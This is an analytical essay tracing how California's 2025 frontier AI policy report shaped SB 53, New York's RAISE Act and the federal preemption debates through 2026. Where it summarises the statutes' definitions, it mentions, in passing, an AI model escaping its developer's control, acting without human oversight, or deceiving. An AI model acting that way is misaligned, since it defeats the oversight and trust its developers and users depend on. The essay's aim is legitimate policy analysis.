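# The California Report on Frontier AI Policy in National and Interstate AI Policy Debates

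## What the California report recommends and what it says about other governments

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), sets out principles for regulating the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three scholars, Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, led the working group that published it on 17 June 2025. They wrote for the governor and legislature of California, but the report soon entered debates elsewhere, over an AI safety law in New York and over whether Congress should override state AI laws. The evidence for its influence on those debates varies in strength. Some documents cite the report, and some states copied SB 53, a California transparency law that followed it in September 2025. In other cases the texts are only similar, and judging whether that similarity shows influence requires knowing what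 the report contains and what other lawmakers had already proposed.

### From the veto to the final text

On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate developers of very large AI models. The bill would have required developers to submit their safety plans to the state attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Developers would also have needed a way to turn those models off.

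In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill singled out models by the cost and amount of computing that went into them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, while a large system performing basic functions would face stringent standards. He also wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not think California should leave the subject to Washington, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

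The same day, the governor's office announced in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) who would help supply that analysis. Li was co-director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research institute. Chayes was dean of the College of Computing, Data Science, and Society at UC Berkeley. In *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), the three promised a draft in early 2025, followed by public comment and a final version by summer. They added that the work was their own scholarship and did not represent their institutions' positions.

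They kept to the timetable and released the draft on 18 March. It ran to 41 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025). They received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society groups. The final version lists 23 names, with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie as lead writers.

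Bommasani and colleagues state that they do not argue "for or against any particular piece of legislation or regulation", and they leave out some subjects entirely, including AI's effects on work and the environmental impact of data centres. The co-leads issued a joint statement when Newsom signed SB 53, three months after the report, and the California Governor's Office (2025) published it with its announcement, but the statement is not part of the report.

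### The proposed system, step by step

The working group starts with foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can then run many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time. Citing an international expert report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the group describes a difficulty in regulating them. If governments act early, on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, harm may occur before they act.

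The group favours rules that produce evidence. Developers know most about their own models, so the state should draw on their expertise and require them to publish what they know. Outsiders should be able to check what developers publish. Bommasani and colleagues call this "trust but verify". An invented company, Ostrel, can illustrate how these recommendations work together. It has 60 employees and has just released a model that it sells to other businesses.

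Disclosure comes first, in five areas:

- **Data acquisition.** Ostrel explains how it obtained its training data, by crawling the web, buying licences or paying people to write. Readers learn that it holds an exclusive licence to one large archive, which matters to its competitors.
- **Safety practices.** Ostrel lists the risks it has found, the measures it took against them and how the two relate. It names help with computer break-ins as a risk and a filter on the model's answers as the remedy.
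- **Security practices.** Ostrel describes how it protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. It turns out to have strict access controls and no programme for detecting theft by insiders.
- **Pre-deployment testing.** Ostrel reports which tests it and others ran before release, how much access the outsiders had and who paid them. One outside firm had the model for four days, at Ostrel's expense.
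- **Downstream impact.** Ostrel, or the cloud companies that host its model, report where customers use it. A large share of the use is in hospitals.

The group wants much of this to be public, because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm. Details that would help an attacker or a competitor could go to a government agency or a certified auditor instead.

Ostrel's account may still be wrong, or Ostrel may not know its own model's faults. So the second step is third-party evaluation, by people with no commercial tie to the developer. According to the group, the obstacle is often legal, because many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research and a researcher who breaks them risks a ban or a lawsuit. The group points to a safe harbour like the one that protects people who look for security flaws in software. With that protection, a university team could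 show that Ostrel's filter fails when a request is in Welsh, and publish the result after giving Ostrel notice. Rival models may share the flaw, so the group also wants a channel for sharing such findings with other companies.

Whistleblowers can reveal facts that only people inside a company can see. Suppose Ostrel's managers released the model without running a test required by the company's own safety framework (its written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks). An employee who reported this might have no protection, because many whistleblower laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, and Ostrel would have broken only its own commitment. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that policymakers "may consider" covering a broader range of conduct, and they discuss extending protection to contractors, at some extra cost to companies. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock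 and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI had gone further, arguing that the law should protect disclosures about risks to public safety even where nobody has violated a law, a regulation or a company policy.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommends incident reporting, which it calls adverse event reporting, to cover what happens after a model is released. If a hospital found that a model had been dropping drug allergies from patient summaries, the developer would have to report this to the authorities, and the hospital could do so voluntarily. The health regulator, which may already have the power to act, would see both reports. The report advises starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because earlier systems in other fields were overwhelmed by trivial reports. It concedes that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory. It also suggests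 that a developer could earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by testing its model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. This fits poorly with its other recommendations, because the state would then hear less about the failures that the tests had missed.

Whether Ostrel has to do any of this depends on a threshold, a rule that imposes duties when some measured quantity exceeds a set value. The group distinguishes four kinds of quantity, and Ostrel's duties depend on which one the rule uses.

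| What the threshold measures | Ostrel's position |
|---|---|
| The developer, for example its headcount | Escapes, with 60 employees |
| The cost of the model, for example training compute | 8 × 10^25 operations: above the EU's line of 10^25, below the 10^26 in President Biden's rescinded executive order |
| The model's abilities, for example in finding software vulnerabilities | Covered if it scores well, but nobody knows until training is over |
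| The model's impact, for example its number of users | Covered if it sells well, but nobody knows until after release |

Bommasani and colleagues advise against headcount and similar measures, which would miss developers such as the small Chinese company DeepSeek. They find ability and impact promising but hard to measure. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, but it predicts risk poorly. The report concludes that compute should not be used alone and may work best as an easy first filter. This partly agrees with Newsom's objection to SB 1047, but it keeps a place for the kind of measure he had criticised.

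The report sets out principles rather than detailed rules. Some commenters had asked for concrete rules and exact definitions of terms such as "incident", but the final version leaves most of that to legislators. This makes the report's influence harder to trace, because legislators can adopt its reasoning but will find almost no statutory language to copy. A bill that combines published safety plans with outside audits may not have drawn on the report at all.

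### Other states and the federal government

In section 1.2, on the wider policy landscape, Bommasani and colleagues mention two such bills, then under consideration in Illinois and New York, that would require frontier developers to publish safety protocols for the most severe risks and undergo annual third-party audits. The references identify them as Illinois HB3506 and New York Assembly Bill A6453A. The New York bill became the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Because the final California report cites the New York bill, it cannot have been the origin of that proposal, though it may have influenced the bill later.

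The group describes the two bills without recommending them. It recommends that states try new policies "while working toward harmonization across jurisdictions", to limit the burden on developers. If California and New York defined an incident differently, Ostrel might have to file two different reports about the same hospital. The group wants to avoid such a patchwork, but in the same sentence it also cites the states' "fundamental obligation to their citizens to keep them safe". It does not explain who should do the harmonising, or whether states should converge on the strictest rule or on a common minimum. Later it adds that states could use the technical expertise of federal AI institutions to run standardised risk evaluations.

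The group says even less about Congress. It writes that well-made state policies can keep open pathways for federal action that gives consumers "a comparable degree of protection". The legal background to this phrase is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can replace state rules altogether, or it can set a national minimum and let stricter state rules stand. The group does not choose between these, so supporters of either one strong national law or a national minimum can quote the sentence. The sentence is much harder to reconcile with a federal measure that removes state protections without replacing them, because "comparable" presupposes some federal protection to compare.

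The historical cases in section 2 tend to support the same view, and tobacco is the clearest example. In the 1950s researchers established a strong link between smoking and lung cancer. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on cigarette packs saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line and fought stronger warnings, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the pack. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that state efforts "were preempted by weaker federal regulation", and that stronger warnings could have changed more people's smoking habits.

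This is a thin argument about preemption. The California report names no federal statute, does not explain how federal law displaced state law, and gives only one example of a state measure, a bill that was only proposed. It also cautions that it is not likening AI companies' motives to those of tobacco firms. Its account of pesticides offers a different model, in which the federal Environmental Protection Agency and California's own regulators work alongside each other and the state issues its own grants and fines. The report also raises a difficulty for state regulation in general, since a state can govern pesticides or buildings within its borders, but computing technologies cross them.

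Much of this emphasis seems to have come late. In their list of revisions, Bommasani and colleagues say they added to the introduction "a more rigorous discussion" of how state policy relates to policy elsewhere, "especially the federal government", and added state-federal dynamics to several case studies. They also added new evidence that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and sharpened their criticism of thresholds based on compute alone.

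In April 2025 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, commented on the draft. CDT (2025) listed the concerns about mandatory disclosure that the draft had discussed: privacy, security, intellectual property, innovation and "transparency washing", meaning disclosure that changes nothing. It asked the working group to address the First Amendment as well, since a duty to disclose can amount to compelled speech. The final version keeps those five headings and adds a sixth, on freedom of expression, which cites CDT's own guide to the subject. CDT also wanted incentives for developers to give outside evaluators access before release. The final version recommends that developers disclose how much access they gave, but proposes no particular incentive for giving it.

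By June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The body of the report never mentions the moratorium, and comes closest when it notes that some comments on California's role arrived "prior to recent developments at the federal level". A press release from the governor's office, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), explicitly contrasted the report with the moratorium in its headline and first paragraphs, and offered the report as a framework for policymakers "across the country". Singer, the report's lead writer, told The Verge's Hayden Field in *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* (2025) that the federal debate had shifted completely since the draft, and that California could lead an effort to harmonise the states' rules.

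## How the report reached New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on 12 June 2025, five days before California's working group released its final report. The final report therefore cannot have shaped the text that passed. Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly, proposed the bill on 5 March, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The draft of the California report came out 13 days later, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version of the bill on 27 March. The draft could have influenced the bill only through amendments made that spring.

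### The bill that passed in June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that passed, covers companies that have spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A smaller model also counts if the developer spent more than $5 million distilling it from a frontier model, which means training it with the larger model or its output.

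Before releasing such a model, the developer must write a safety and security protocol and publish it with redactions. It must also record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and report any safety incident within 72 hours. It may not release a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

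Much of the RAISE Act resembles SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. SB 1047 also set its thresholds at 10^26 operations and $100 million, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill's successor by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An earlier paper by the committee's analyst, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, 2025), explains that SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The working group recommended no such ban. The resemblance does not prove that the RAISE Act drew on SB 1047, but it is closer than the act's general overlap with the California report on published safety plans and incident reporting.

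New York seems to have moved away from the working group's advice on third-party audits. Bommasani and colleagues describe the New York bill as requiring them annually, citing an earlier print. The text that passed has no audit requirement, so legislators apparently removed it in a later amendment. Two law firm accounts still list audits among the original act's duties: Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Cooley also lists whistleblower protections, which the passed text lacks as well.

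The bill's sponsor argued for it using sources other than the draft. In his press release on the bill's passage, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report, the survey led by Bengio on which the working group also relied. He also quoted OpenAI's finding that its latest model was "on the cusp" of helping novices reproduce a known biological threat. Bommasani and colleagues quote the same OpenAI passage. This shared evidence could explain why the sponsors and the working group made similar arguments, even without any direct link between them.

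### What the sponsors took from the report

The first direct citation came on 21 August 2025, while the bill was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported critics' warnings that the bill could slow innovation and fracture national policy. The sponsors responded with a press release about the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI, which Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow. The sponsors said this showed that the talk of safeguards being unworkable or bad for business "was always a lie" (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*).

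The background notes to that release cite "one recent report" for the warning that the chance to set up effective rules for AI "may not remain open indefinitely". They link to the final California report on the California governor's website but don't name the report or the working group. The sponsors took a warning about timing from the report, but none of its recommendations on disclosure, evaluation or whistleblowers. The citation is good evidence that they or their staff knew the report and found it useful in argument, but it cannot show that the report changed the bill, because the legislature had voted ten weeks earlier.

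Bores and Gounardes used the same quotation in a press release on 29 September, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The release, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), is mostly about the new California law. The sponsors argued that without federal leadership the two states could create "a new, de facto national standard". In effect, this answered the complaint about fractured policy, but the two texts then still differed on deadlines, penalties and the ban on risky model releases.

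The sponsors' European argument was also weaker than they made it sound. A company that signs the EU's code presumably thinks it can follow that code, but its signature does not show that it could comply with New York's ban, which depended on the undefined word "unreasonable". The sponsors had a better answer on cost. Gounardes had already said in June that the bill applied only to the largest developers, many of which had promised to write safety plans anyway, and that a legal duty would stop any of them from gaining by cutting corners.

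### SB 53 and its debt to the report

SB 53 also began before the report. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) dates the proposal to 7 January 2025. Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, also wrote SB 53. The bill grew considerably after the report came out. In July its subject line still listed only whistleblowers, foundation models and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, but the text had gained long provisions on transparency and incident reporting.

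There is direct evidence that the report influenced these provisions. Bennett wrote in the July analysis that the bill "seeks to implement the recommendations of the Working Group Report". The committee then relied on the report to propose further changes, including annual third-party audits from 2030, a date meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The committee's September analysis again describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. When Newsom signed the bill, the California Governor's Office published a statement in which Wiener thanked him for convening the working group.

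The RAISE Act's opening findings, which explain the legislature's reasons but impose no duties, credit the working group with "sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence" and later name the report. Other findings repeat the report's key principles almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues call whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing "key instruments to increase transparency", but the corresponding finding in AGORA's copy of the act leaves out third-party evaluations.

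The act requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, to publish a short report with each new model, giving details such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, which the act calls a frontier AI framework, describing how they approach ten subjects, from the capabilities that could make a model dangerous to the security of unreleased model weights. They must follow the framework, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. With each release, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

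All this concerns "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
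- by escaping its developer's or user's control.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The RAISE Act adopts only part of the report. The invented company Ostrel would have no obligations under it, because its training run falls below the threshold. Even the largest developers need not disclose how they acquired their training data or where customers use their models, two of the five areas in which the working group wanted disclosure. A developer would not normally have to report a model that dropped drug allergies from patient summaries, since the act's list of incidents covers catastrophic harm, injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, and certain kinds of deception by a model.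 The act gives independent researchers no safe harbour. Large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but they do not have to use any.

SB 53 follows the report more closely on whistleblowers. An employee who works on these risks may report a specific and substantial danger to public safety even if the company has broken no law. The employee may also report a large developer for ignoring its own framework, because that violates the act.

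Some of the gaps between the report and SB 53 came from late concessions to the bill's opponents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, by September legislators had dropped the audits, removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The attorney general lost the power to redefine who was covered. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend updates each year, though the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only the legislature can adopt them. This partly follows the working group's advice that thresholds should change with the technology. New York could therefore copy only a reduced version of the report's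 ideas from SB 53.

### Hochul's amendments

After lobbying by the technology industry, Hochul proposed changes to scale back the RAISE Act (Ha, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, 2025). She signed the June text on 19 December 2025, and legislators agreed to make her changes in the new year. In her approval memo, she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She also announced that developers would publish frameworks "with standardized criteria" and that a new state office would receive incident reports, in a passage Davis Wright Tremaine reproduced in December. Neither passage mentions California or the report.

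The lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025) judged that the negotiated changes had considerably reduced the act's reach. Bores was more positive. In a statement quoted in IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, he said the law had "raised the floor for what AI safety legislation can look like". Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

The amending bill, New York State Senate (2026), repeals the June text and replaces it with a new one. The new text clearly draws on California's legislation, though it never mentions the state. Its first finding repeats California's claim to lead the world in AI, with the state's name changed to New York. The second keeps "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits that AI could bring to New Yorkers.

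Some of the report's wording entered New York law through these findings. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that policymakers could "protect consumers, leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices". SB 53 and the New York act both repeat that phrase. New York also kept the sentence about transparency advancing "accountability, competition, and public trust", and a slightly altered one on incident reporting. It dropped the finding on whistleblowers and both findings that credit the working group or its report, so the statute does not identify the source of these passages. The overlap is evidence that the act was modelled on SB 53, and it is the most exact trace of the report in New York's statute.

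The duties changed as follows.

| | RAISE as passed (June 2025) | SB 53 as signed (September 2025) | RAISE as amended (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53, with exemptions for academic research and a state-backed computing consortium |
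| Safety framework | Published safety and security protocol | Published frontier AI framework on ten subjects | The same ten subjects, described "in detail" |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whistleblower protection | No specific provision | Yes, for employees who work on critical safety risks | No specific provision |
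| Ban on releases posing "unreasonable" risk | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Several amendments, which came through SB 53, brought the RAISE Act closer to the working group's recommendations. Developers must now publish a report with each new model, and the largest developers must state how far outside evaluators were involved. Members of the public can report incidents, and the new office can forward those reports to other agencies, much as the group had proposed for harms that existing regulators could address. The office may also accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule, so that a developer does not have to meet two different standards for the same incident.

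Other changes brought New York's act closer to SB 53 but not to the report. The report did not propose a $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty for a first violation, or the removal of any state's ban on dangerous releases. The amended act no longer covers distilled models separately, though the final version of the report had added distillation to its discussion of thresholds. In one sense, every provision that New York copied served the report's call for harmonisation between states. But California could have served it equally well by copying New York, so that recommendation does not explain why the lighter rules prevailed.

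New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but adopted California's shorter list of what counts as one. The June text required a report of stolen model weights, even if nobody was hurt, whenever the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. The change has some support in the report, because the working group had advised states to begin with a narrow definition, but it also means that New York loses early warnings.

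The amended act falls short of the report's advice on checking developers' claims. New York removed the duty to keep test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests. It also declined to copy California's whistleblower chapter, which would have been the act's largest addition from the report. The sources published with the amendments contain no explanation for leaving it out.

Law firms agree that the main provisions came from California. Cooley describes the framework requirements as copied from SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The Carnegie Endowment has also published analyses linking these laws, but it has a stake in the report's influence because Cuéllar is its president and Singer works there.

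New York added its own requirement that large developers file an ownership statement, renew it every two years and help fund the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can also issue regulations requiring further reporting, a power that Cooley contrasts with California's law. New York could therefore depart from SB 53 again without another vote in the legislature.

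## The report and federal proposals to pause or override state AI laws

When the California working group published its final report on 17 June 2025, Congress was debating whether states should regulate AI. The House had passed a moratorium on state AI laws in May as part of H.R. 1, a budget package that President Trump called the "big, beautiful bill". The Senate was still rewriting its own version, and either version could have stopped California from enforcing a law based on the report.

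### The two moratorium texts

The House version would have directly barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. According to Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, states could have kept laws whose main purpose was to help people adopt AI, for example by speeding up permits, and general laws that covered AI along with other technologies. They could also have kept provisions that imposed criminal liability.

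Haykel, who works for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports state AI laws, reviewed existing state laws to see which would survive the proposed ban. The ban would probably have blocked a Utah law that makes businesses disclose some uses of generative AI to consumers and an Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment. Texas's privacy law was harder to classify, because it covers personal data in general but lets people opt out of automated profiling. A New Hampshire law restricting state agencies' own use of AI would probably have survived, since it does not regulate interstate commerce. The ban would clearly have covered bills like SB 1047 and the RAISE Act.

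The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, released a different text on 5 June. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority but restricts what else they can contain. Cruz's text therefore linked the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for internet connections. Haykel read it as requiring states that wanted BEAD money to pause their AI rules. The text also dropped the exception for criminal laws.

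Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a paper for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, instead reads the same text as still a nationwide ban, which would have bound states whether or not they took the money. Cruz tied the ban more closely to funding after the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the budget rules, raised concerns. The new version applied to $500 million in additional broadband money, but the Center argued that it probably put the programme's full $42.5 billion at risk. A state deciding whether to enforce an AI law would not have known how much it stood to lose.

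### How Newsom used the report

The California Governor's Office contrasted the report with the moratorium in a press release on 17 June, which quoted Newsom accusing Trump of taking the country "back to the past by dismantling laws protecting public safety". The laws it listed were bans on AI-generated child pornography, deepfake pornography and robocall scams against the elderly. These had little to do with frontier models, and the working group had not recommended any of them. The House text's exception for criminal provisions might have saved some of these laws, but the Senate text had no such exception.

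The release names Chayes, Li and Cuéllar but quotes only Newsom, so it is not evidence that they opposed the moratorium. Their report takes a milder position, that federal action should give consumers a "comparable degree of protection". Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study* quoted that passage immediately after describing the moratorium, linking the two, which the working group had not done.

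The main documents from the congressional debate contain few other direct uses of the report. California Democrats in the House wrote to Senate leaders on 5 June, too early to cite the final version, and objected to blocking state rules "without any meaningful federal alternative" (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Alvarez also argued for a federal floor, for reasons similar to the working group's, but did not discuss the report.

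More than 70 House Democrats signed another letter on 26 November, which the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) also published. They called SB 53 "a common-sense framework" and cited Newsom's signing message, but not the report. They also quoted OpenAI's praise for the law as a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". By then, the statute had become more useful in argument than the report behind it, because members of Congress could point to a law that developers had publicly accepted.

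### The Senate vote and what followed

On 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget package. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed on a five-year version, but Blackburn then turned against it, arguing that Congress should first pass its own protections for children and online privacy.

In their November letter, House Democrats treat the vote as a clear bipartisan rejection of the idea of a moratorium on state AI laws. Alvarez, who also opposed the moratorium, more cautiously attributes its defeat to poor drafting and the awkward changes needed to fit the budget rules. Cruz voted with the majority and then promised to bring the proposal back, which supports Alvarez's reading.

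The next attempt came in November, when House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Because the bill would not go through budget reconciliation, it would have needed 60 votes in the Senate and therefore some Democratic support. They dropped the provision, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, had called it "controversial".

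Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. The order also put some of those states' remaining BEAD money at risk. The House Democrats had warned of these measures two weeks earlier, after reports about a draft. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 still took effect on 1 January 2026.

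The order also asked for a proposal to Congress, which the White House published in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep general laws against fraud, laws protecting children and consumers, and control over their own use of AI. They would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". For example, a state could regulate a hospital that uses a model but not the company that trained it.

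### The argument over one national rule

Supporters of preemption base their case on the differences between state rules. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, wrote the two main House bills of 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte's office announced the second bill in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, promising that it would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations".

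State laws on frontier models differ less than this suggests. New York rewrote the RAISE Act to match most of SB 53, and a developer that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's ordinary 15-day deadline. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that, more broadly, states have enacted modest measures close to existing industry practice, while the strictest bills have failed. State AI laws differ much more outside this field. Illinois regulates hiring, Utah regulates disclosure to consumers, and Texas regulates profiling.

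Opponents of preemption often cite this convergence, but it also supports the case for preemption. If the states already agree, they would lose little at first under a federal law that copied their rules. They would mainly lose the power to respond to new problems before Congress does.

A second argument for preemption is that a single rule could save start-ups and other small companies considerable compliance costs, which Haykel accepts despite criticizing the moratorium. This argument is plausible for employment or privacy laws, which can apply to ordinary businesses, but weak against SB 53, because most of that law's duties apply only to very large developers. Alvarez argues that large companies would gain at least as much from preemption as small ones. Large companies lobbied for the moratorium, and some had opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them the uniform rules they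 say they want.

Supporters also appeal to national competition and security. The White House argues that AI development affects foreign policy, which states do not control. The working group had conceded part of this when it noted that computing technologies cross state borders. The House Democrats reply that clear rules help innovation by building public trust. Their best evidence is that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and that OpenAI and Meta welcomed it. This suggests that these companies could accept the law, but it does not show how the law affects competition.

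Even if all three arguments are right, they support a national standard, which the moratorium did not contain. Alvarez accepts that preemption is sometimes appropriate and cites the Clean Air Act as a model because it sets a federal baseline and has let California adopt stricter rules for cars. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that overriding state laws before federal rules exist could leave a gap in protection. By mid-2026 Obernolte had accepted part of this objection, and the bills he wrote with Trahan combined federal duties with limits on state powers.

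### Would federal law give comparable protection?

A reader can use "comparable" as a test for legislation by asking which state protections a bill would remove, what would replace them and whether the replacement would arrive in time. The answers below apply this test, but the working group did not define the word or propose using it this way, and might have weighed the bills differently.

| Proposal | State rules displaced | Federal duties offered | Length of preemption |
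|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI-specific laws | None | Ten years, later five |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits, whistleblower protection | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | Safety frameworks, faster incident reports, audits, licensed verifiers, emergency orders | No end date |
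| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, extent unpublished | Duty of care, power to block releases | Unpublished |

The case for the moratorium fails because Congress offered nothing in return for the state laws it would have blocked. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were not yet law in June 2025, so the immediate losses would have been in fields such as employment and consumer disclosure.

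#### The June 2026 draft

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Trahan had signed the November letter against the moratorium, but the letter's main objection was to removing state rules without a federal alternative, which the draft supplied. That position is close to the working group's on federal action, but the resemblance is not evidence that Trahan took it from the report.

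The evidence for an indirect link is better. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the draft as raising leading state laws to nationwide standards, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft closely tracks SB 53, the RAISE Act and a new Illinois law, SB 315. Some of the report's recommendations therefore reached Congress through SB 53.

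On catastrophic risk, the draft offered at least comparable protection in most respects. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and could be fined up to $1 million a day for violations, rather than SB 53's $1 million per violation. The draft also required third-party audits, which neither state's law does. State attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules.

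The draft was weaker in other areas. It would have replaced New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with a 15-day one. Trahan's office also acknowledged that the draft would displace California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The working group had wanted this kind of disclosure, and the catastrophic-risk rules would not have replaced it.

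Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that the draft took the existing floor for state legislation and made it "a federal ceiling". The three-year limit partly addressed this objection, since states could have legislated on the subject again afterwards. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concluded that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

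#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would preempt state law only on transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. California's law on training data would therefore probably survive, except where it served to assess catastrophic risks.

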